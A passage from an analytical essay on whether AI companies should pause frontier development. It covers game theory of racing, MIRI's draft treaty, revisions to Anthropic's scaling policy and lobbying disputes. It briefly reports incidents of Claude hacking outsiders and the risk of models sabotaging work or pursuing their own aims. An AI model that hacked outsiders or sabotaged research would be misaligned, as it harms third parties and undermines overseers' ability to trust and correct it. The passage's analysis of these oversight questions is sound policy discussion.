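Irving also argues that a lone pause is in one respect easier than a joint one, because the company can define the pause by its existing teams and projects without having to agree with Google on what counts as a frontier training run. Over time it would work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. The weak spot is probably the move to product work. An engineer who spends the pause making Claude better at long programming jobs improves the product but also makes the model more useful for building its successor.

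### A game with two companies

Game theory can show when a rival would follow. Suppose that Anthropic and one rival each choose to race or to pause, and score each outcome by how good it is for the company, counting both its profits and its chance of dying in a catastrophe along with everyone else. If both race, each gets 1. A company that pauses alone gets 0. The other two payoffs could plausibly go either way:

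| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One pauses, one races | 0 for the pauser, 4 for the racer | 0 for the pauser, 3 for the racer |
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival does better by racing, whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic races, the rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If Anthropic pauses, the rival gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. So if Anthropic pauses alone, the rival gets its best outcome.

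The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. Here, too, the rival races if it expects Anthropic to race. But once it sees that Anthropic has paused, it gets 4 from pausing and only 3 from racing, so it pauses as well. Both companies may have been racing for years only because neither trusted the other to stop.

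If Anthropic has to choose without knowing what its rival will do, its best choice can depend on *p*, the chance that the rival pauses. In the stag hunt, pausing gives Anthropic 4*p* on average and racing gives it 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

Irving's time limit makes a big difference to both games. Suppose the companies play the stag hunt once a quarter for nine quarters. Anthropic pauses in the first, and then either the rival joins for the other eight or Anthropic resumes. Anthropic loses 1 point in the first quarter, but if the rival joins it gains 3 points in each later quarter, or 24 in all. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is better than 1 in 24, or about 4%. But falling behind could have lasting effects. If Anthropic also lost half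 a point in each later quarter after a failed trial, the chance would have to be at least 18%.

The time limit also helps in the prisoner's dilemma, because it gives the rival a reason to pause that a permanent lone pause would not. If the rival races through the first quarter and Anthropic then resumes, the rival gets 4 + 8 × 1 = 12 points. If it pauses in time to stop Anthropic from resuming, it gets at least 9 × 3 = 27.

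But this works only if the companies still have future cooperation to lose. If both know which quarter is the last, each can cheat in it without punishment. Expecting this, neither has much reason to hold back in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter. Uncertainty about the end date reduces the problem. Superintelligence makes it worse, because a company that expects to win everything by getting there first won't be deterred by the threat that Anthropic will resume training the next quarter.

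### Which game are the companies playing?

The employees who signed the July petition on pacing the frontier blamed fierce competitive pressure and wrote that no company could bear the consequences of slowing down alone. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report, calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the petition fits the stag hunt equally well because a company that pauses alone gets 0 in both games. To tell which game it is, we would need to know what OpenAI would do after Anthropic had credibly stopped.

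There are some hints that Anthropic's rivals would rather pause together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in July that controlling the pace of development was in everyone's interest, and that OpenAI had helped to word the petition. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. People would say such things if they saw their situation as a stag hunt, but also if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would want the others to slow down. Actions would be better evidence. As Huamani and Chan point out, the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, yet their proposals depend on mutual action and partly on government.

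The payoffs also depend on what the rival believes. An executive who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is tiny will see mostly profit in racing alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. An executive who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger should prefer a joint pause to winning. Raising awareness of the danger could therefore change the game for a particular company from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which it prefers a joint pause. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would be much more likely to work after that change than before it.

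A pause is harder to achieve with more than two companies. Suppose it pays off only if everyone joins, and each rival would join with a probability of 80%. With one rival, that is well above the one-half needed to make pausing the right choice in the stag hunt. With three, the chance that all of them join is 0.8³, or 51%, which is barely enough. A fourth, perhaps in China, lowers it to 41%, so Anthropic should race, even though every company in the example would rather pause and each rival probably would. The real odds may be better, because a company is more likely to join when others already have. They are worse if a single careless company can spoil the pause, as Decker expects.

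China also differs from a fourth American company because the Chinese government has a say in how its AI companies act. In November the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, Washington and Beijing are in something closer to a stag hunt, or in a prisoner's dilemma they expect to repeat for a long time. But states don't always do what is rational for them, and Anthropic can't pause on behalf of the United States. At most, it can make it easier for Washington to order an American pause.

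### Promising to stop if others do

A conditional pledge seems to avoid most of this trouble. If both companies make binding promises to pause when the other does, they can only pause together or race together, and in both games each company prefers to pause together. A lone pause solves only the stag hunt, unless the threat to resume is convincing.

Some protesters have asked chief executives to commit to pausing if their rivals do too. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London to get its chief, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies did. The request is modest, because a company that makes such a pledge loses nothing unless its rivals also stop. A company that has blamed the race for its own speed would need to explain why it refused.

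Irving doubts that such pledges are easier to get than a pause. A company with a conditional pledge has to decide whether its rivals have stopped, and then act on ambiguous evidence and guesses about their motives, which companies don't usually do. For example, OpenAI might stop its large training runs but keep improving an existing model with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's managers could honestly say that OpenAI hadn't paused, and OpenAI's managers could honestly say that they were waiting for Anthropic.

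Better drafting could solve part of this problem. Treaties often take effect a fixed time after the last necessary country has ratified them. A pledge could similarly require all named companies to stop 30 days after the last one signs, under one written definition of stopping, so that no company would have to go first. Someone would still have to check that they had all stopped, because in the prisoner's dilemma each company has a reason to cheat once the others have stopped. Promises have also proved easy to change in this industry. Futurism reported in June that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop training a system if it couldn't guarantee proper safeguards.

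### Building a lead and spending it late

Even without a pledge or treaty, Anthropic could spend its lead on alignment research at the last moment. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to do this, then complete the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that would end the danger from everyone else's systems.

CA23 considers the plan one of very few complete plans for reaching lasting safety, and says it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But the plan requires a lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month.

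How bad this is depends on which companies count as competitors. Alexander's Plan C relies on the joint lead of all the companies that take alignment seriously. If OpenAI and Google would pause with Anthropic, its one-month lead over OpenAI doesn't matter, and the gap that matters is between those three and the next company. If they wouldn't, Anthropic has about four weeks to do work that, according to Hubinger, nobody has a plan for yet.

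The company could get more out of those weeks by using AI models to do alignment research. If models made the research ten times faster, a month would produce ten months of progress. Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty, doubt that a company should rely on this. The first models able to do such research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The models might also be misaligned, in which case the company would be relying on the same systems it was trying to fix. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan could work with much more caution than the field shows today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

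In late November, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized Plan C on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants the United States to race and dominate. Buterin finds Alexander's version wiser and kinder in tone but writes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up so that they can act before the bad guys do. Buterin also cites an older essay against Alexander. In that essay, Alexander preferred "asymmetric weapons" such as logical argument, which help people more when they are right, whereas speed helps whoever is fast.

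Alexander replies that he favors win-win bargains too, which is why both of his plans include a joint pause (quoted in part in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that the companies in Plan C might fail to agree on one.

Buterin's comparison leaves out the part of Plan C in which the leaders stop and use up their lead. That difference is real, but nobody can observe it until the time comes to stop. Until then, a company that will stop and one that won't both hire the same people, buy the same chips and train the largest models they can. Rivals have to respond to what they can see, so they speed up in either case. Even the company's own managers can't be sure they will stop, since they would have to do it when stopping was most expensive and the model looked most useful. A public commitment to stop, with a trigger and an outside judge, would give some evidence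 in advance that the company would do so.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterward

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, would start with a pause instead of ending with one. Its researcher Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the proposal on December 1:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious.
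2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If, and only if, the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

This is close to Irving's limited pause, but for a country. Both plans include a fallback if nobody follows, which addresses Alexander's objection.

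Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do by itself. In Lifland's view, getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore doubts that a domestic slowdown is enough and wants an international deal, though he supports several of Amodei's domestic proposals.

A pause would use up the lead that American developers would need for the fallback of going "as slowly as possible". In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause could last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If talks with China took four of those months and then failed, American developers would have a two-month lead left. Arms control negotiations usually take years, so either the pause would have to produce a quick sign of Chinese interest, such as a matching halt at one or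 two named companies, or Washington would have to let development resume during the talks. Resuming would weaken the signal, though some slowing would still be possible.

On the other hand, if the United States keeps accelerating until a deal is ready, Beijing may see little reason to discuss stopping. The most important unknown in Lifland's plan is how much an American halt would change Beijing's mind, and no experiment at a single company can answer that.

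### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that such talks could aim for. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and other countries would join, under pressure if necessary. A deal between the United States and China alone wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

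The main limit is on the total number of calculations in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. Developers could still make specialized systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

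To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose that they trace sales, monitor electricity use, send inspectors at short notice, protect whistleblowers and use their spies. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The limit is so low because a larger secret cluster could train a model much faster. An H100 can manage roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²². A cluster of 1,600 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week.

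Limiting chips alone wouldn't be enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run at the permitted maximum could do what one 243 times larger does today. They therefore want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and watch for secret work.

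Penalties for a country that openly breaks the rules start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its project by other means. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues list many of the draft's serious weaknesses. It would give up the American lead and some of the benefits of AI, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that a government could abuse, though they argue that a private company controlling a superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. Because the chips would still exist, a country that withdrew could quickly resume AI development. And as of late 2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency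 and confidence-building measures, which governments could agree to long before a ban.

In November 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. It was meant to take effect before anyone had trained a model that could automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which is far more intrusive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which is a step toward automating research, though not the same thing. Each stronger model that Anthropic builds while it presses for an agreement could make the agreement harder to verify. If the company wants an agreement, it has a reason to slow down before the negotiations succeed.

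## Has Anthropic kept the standards it asks others to copy?

The race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic, and they can copy it as easily when it loosens a rule as when it adopts one. Amodei says people at other companies have cited Anthropic's RSP to argue for stricter rules there. If Anthropic weakens the RSP, colleagues who oppose stricter rules could cite the weaker version.

A change to a rule isn't necessarily a retreat. When Anthropic issued the first RSP in 2023, its models did little more than chat, and some of the rules were likely to turn out wrong. But companies tend to notice a rule's flaws just when following it becomes burdensome. So it matters when Anthropic changed each rule and what replaced it.

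### The original promise

The first RSP, which Anthropic published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

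Anthropic promised that if its safeguards weren't ready, it would pause until they were. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first big revision, describes the 2023 version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite of February 2026, contains the same sentence.

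A footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, compares its successive wordings. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" being about to bring on a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it was enough that another developer, whether or not it was a bad actor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

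### Changes in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 revision also extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams test often rather than well. It also admitted to some breaches of the old policy, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public log of changes. One round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. This was more serious because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk was low. Few outsiders would have discovered either breach, so Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them.

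In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic made a small change to its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. The timing was awkward because later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger ASL-3, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out at the time. Anthropic's explanation was that ASL-3 mainly guards against large numbers of amateurs getting help with weapons, and that these amateurs are more likely to trick a public model than to steal one.

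That is a reasonable argument, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, gives another one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even technical staff with authorized access, and that this would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Under the 2023 promise, though, a shortage of time was supposed to delay the model, and Anthropic instead clarified the standard and released the model.

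### What version 3 changed

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on February 17, in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. Version 3 came out a week later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Security that could keep out state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

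Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. It weakened its commitment to future safeguards, though Williams and Freund stress that it didn't lower any already in place. As they describe the change, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic added two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a list of goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it calls them "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is a fairly easy goal, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

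The other new publication is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic has to estimate how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve the report unless a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it. This is a good rule because the company has to put its most convenient excuse in writing and defend it to people with less reason to accept it.

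Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it clearly leads in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

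The most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and at least one is careless. None of the three commitments would then require Anthropic to delay. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases those commitments don't cover, which is welcome but isn't a commitment.

### The threshold for automated research

One rule in Anthropic's old policy concerned the danger that Favaro and Clark wrote about in June. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later,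 Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3 of the policy.

The replacement is much higher. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, puts it at the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic gives an example of doubling. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computation and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of

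3 × 3 = 9 times.

Doubling the pace means getting two such years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic had already revised this definition in April. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasons that steady progress gives no sign of a runaway process, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition may work well for recognizing recursive self-improvement once it has started, but a company needs an earlier warning to prepare. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

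### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk. It wrote that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped its promise as a precaution, before any rival had forced it to choose between the promise and its position.

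Anthropic (2026) gives more practical reasons in its announcement of version 3. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it couldn't tell whether models had crossed one. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile, the US government cared more about competitiveness. Some safeguards expected at the higher levels may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND says that its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

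Karnofsky thinks the old rules were making safety work worse. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting models so much that it would amount to a pause. Staff could therefore choose between long shots and gradual improvements that would fall short, and they lost the urgency they had brought to ASL-3. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would also have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt this put pressure on its risk assessments.

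He is probably right about the incentive. If a finding of danger would close the business for two years, the people looking for danger will feel some pressure not to find it. But Anthropic could have kept the rule and let METR or a government institute do the measuring, since neither would lose revenue by deciding that a model was too dangerous. An outsider could then have forced Anthropic to close, which is a lot for a company to accept, though airlines and drug companies live with something similar.

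Karnofsky also says a large voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards and to give legislators something to build on. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal stake in the company's success, but he had been arguing for escape clauses since 2023.

### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in a way it couldn't later undo, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in this way. The commenter says employees disputed that Anthropic had ever promised not to push AI capabilities forward, and offered the RSP as the commitment to hold it to. Another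 commenter says that people had made career decisions because of the RSP. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the RSP and followed its own procedure when it did, so in that narrow sense it broke no rule. But a company that calls something "a public commitment" for more than two years should expect people to rely on it, and an exception in a footnote doesn't change what most of them understood. Those people have a fair complaint. The revision also makes Anthropic's other promises less valuable, including Amodei's promise to stop if he ever decides that AI can't be built safely.

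Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he'd ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. (Beneath *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which quotes him, a reader who wanted to give him the credit asked where he had said so beforehand.)

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* of a worry that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Risk Reports should help a little, because readers can compare each one with the last. But nobody has to stop if a report shows more risk than the previous one.

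Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the lack of laws. AIChief's *Anthropic's Self-Woven Snare*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch interview, reports his view that without strong regulation there is little to protect the companies themselves. If Anthropic dropped the promise because rivals wouldn't make the same one, as it says, a law binding all of them would have let it keep the promise. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

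Their verdict is more favorable than most. They began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one, mainly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports add valuable transparency and help make up for what Anthropic removed. Losing the pause also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They would rather Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and use the escape clause. They also suggest some easy promises that Anthropic could have made by itself, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that either promise depends on what OpenAI does.

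### If rivals copied version 3

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and the faster pace becomes a reason to loosen them further. Williams and Freund feared that rivals would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and three rivals had weakened or removed promises to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". They still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+.

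Version 3 could fail to prevent a race even if rivals copied it faithfully. Suppose three equally advanced companies each adopt Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors once they can all show that the risk is contained. If all three are careful, each has to stay careful. But if none of them is, the condition hasn't been met, and all three can race without breaking their policies. As in the stag hunt, each company's caution depends on the others'. The old promise, despite its faults, told a company what to do regardless of what its competitors did.

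The commitment for a company that is clearly ahead avoids this problem, because the leader has to be careful first, but it doesn't apply when the race is close.

### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked what Anthropic really was and listed nine things that troubled him. Amodei answered at length, and Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
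|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own team designing chips | Ordinary business, and older than his call for pacing |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends huge amounts of computing on speeding up AI research | The same |
| RSP version 3 dropped the promise to slow down or stop alone | The company needed flexibility |
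| It wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needed flexibility |
| It told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders came from a "misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, then walked this back | Could have been handled better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
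| Its draft bill would have overridden much state law | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three, though Mowshowitz reads him as thinking a company that never made such mistakes would be too cautious.

The letter to Congress looks like the worst of them. Amodei says public analysis of risk is one of the ways the race to the top works. Anthropic gave legislators a reassuring explanation of its model's misconduct and then had to withdraw it, which gives readers a reason not to accept its next one right away.

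The compliance framework deserves more attention than it has had. Anthropic wrote it to satisfy laws such as SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, and describes the RSP as voluntary. The law therefore probably binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, which is weaker, and breaking the RSP would be embarrassing but not illegal. Anthropic can reply that a company will promise less if every ambitious goal becomes a legal duty. That's true, but Amodei also lists SB 53 first among the things Anthropic got right.

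That list also has nine items, including the strict biological safeguards and the delay of the Mythos models until June. Amodei told Calvin that the safeguards are strict because trials of how much the models help with biology had worrying results, and because Anthropic had blocked what looked like attempts to use its models for weapons. Other items include his essay on AI policy, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, detailed safety reports, a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, and a fight with the Pentagon.

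In February, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful use", but Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. PoweredByAI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026), a repost of the TechCrunch interview, puts the contract at up to $200 million. President Trump cancelled it, and the Pentagon then named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars its products from defense contracts. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* notes that this dispute and the end of the pause promise became news in the same week. Anthropic thus kept its bans despite a large immediate cost, but gave up a promise that might have been very expensive later.

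Tegmark praised the refusal, but he also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's. It probably does as evidence of good faith, but it's weaker evidence that Anthropic keeps its published rules, because no published rule required most of the nine items. The exception is the biological safeguards, which came out of the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the RSP. So one of the best items on Amodei's list came from the older kind of commitment, with a definite standard that Anthropic had to meet before it could release a model.

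### The leaked draft bill

In mid-October, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. The main objection was to preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Calvin thought some of the wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that the bill set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block them instead.

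Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published an explanation of the draft bill, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only narrowly, and only with a very strong federal standard. The draft let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their common law on liability. He said preemption had to be part of the discussion because some members of Congress wouldn't vote for any bill that didn't limit regulation. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

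Mowshowitz replied that the draft wasn't a very strong federal standard and so failed Anthropic's own test. He also thought it a bad sign that the company would offer such a bill as a starting point, since negotiators rarely end up with more than they first asked for.

To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to go to a federal court with an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino compared this to urgent cases of workplace safety or chemical risk, and said that courts should guard against abuse of such a large power. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, and that even in workplace cases the government can get a temporary order without warning the company. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. The draft was much weaker than what Amodei had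 asked for in June, a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an airliner without going to a judge first.

Cimino said the risk thresholds came straight from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Amodei's ideas on pacing weren't in the draft because they were too new.

In November, Amodei said that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may add to. That is close to the opposite of preemption, and an improvement if Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for it. But congressional offices had had the draft since September at the latest, and Anthropic announced its corrections only after the leak, though perhaps it would have made them anyway. For a few weeks, rivals who wanted a reason to lobby for weak federal rules could have pointed to Anthropic's draft.

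### What outsiders can check

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic designed to choose a majority of its board, is best placed to check on the company from the inside. The trustees receive the Risk Reports and staff criticisms of them. Since April 2026 they can also demand an outside review, and they must approve the reviewers. They have less power over the RSP itself, because the board only has to consult them before changing it. In principle, they could still replace directors who severely weakened it.

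The public can read what powers the trust has but can learn little about how the trustees use them. The RSP doesn't require the trustees to publish their advice or explain a vote, and a review they request can be private.

Outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything in a Risk Report, and the company can't stop them from publishing criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic has to complete a full review only if the trustees ask for one, or if a model has crossed the high threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and they may finish after Anthropic has made its decision. Anthropic has invited some scrutiny voluntarily. In October, METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low, according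 to Mowshowitz.

Employees are another check. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns, and it has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP. Until July, it had to show the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Now it has to show them to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with a few omissions. Anthropic understandably wants to protect very sensitive information as it grows, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

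Anthropic has a stronger reason to be accurate in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale than in a blog post, because American companies and their directors can be sued over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. Investors can check its accounts, main shareholders, legal structure and the dangers it admits to, and as a listed company it has to keep reporting. But securities law is meant to protect investors financially, and it doesn't require a company to publish its safety tests, disclose how much computing power its alignment researchers get, or show that a model is safe.

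Selling shares to the public also made Anthropic's legal purpose a little easier to enforce. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose. They need 2% of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. Courts still give directors wide discretion in such cases.

Almost none of these checks apply to private lobbying. The trustees don't have to approve draft legislation, Risk Reports don't cover it, and the public learned what Anthropic had proposed to Congress because somebody leaked it.

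## Did rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices?

Anthropic's rivals now do several things that Anthropic did first. That isn't enough to show that the race to the top works, because the rivals might have done the same anyway. The leading companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and answer to the same governments, so they would sometimes make similar changes in quick succession even if the others ignored Anthropic.

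Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. The rival acted later than Anthropic.
2. Someone can show a channel of influence, such as a published method that the rival used, or staff who pointed to Anthropic's example.
3. The rival or its staff credit Anthropic.
4. No other cause, such as a law or a scandal, explains the change as well.

If a rival adopted a safety practice after Anthropic did, that alone is weak evidence of influence, because a company that announces things early will often look like a leader. Rivals' failure to credit Anthropic is also weak evidence against influence, since companies seldom praise their competitors in public. Judging whether Anthropic influenced a rival mostly requires looking for other reasons the rival might have adopted the practice.

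### The first safety frameworks

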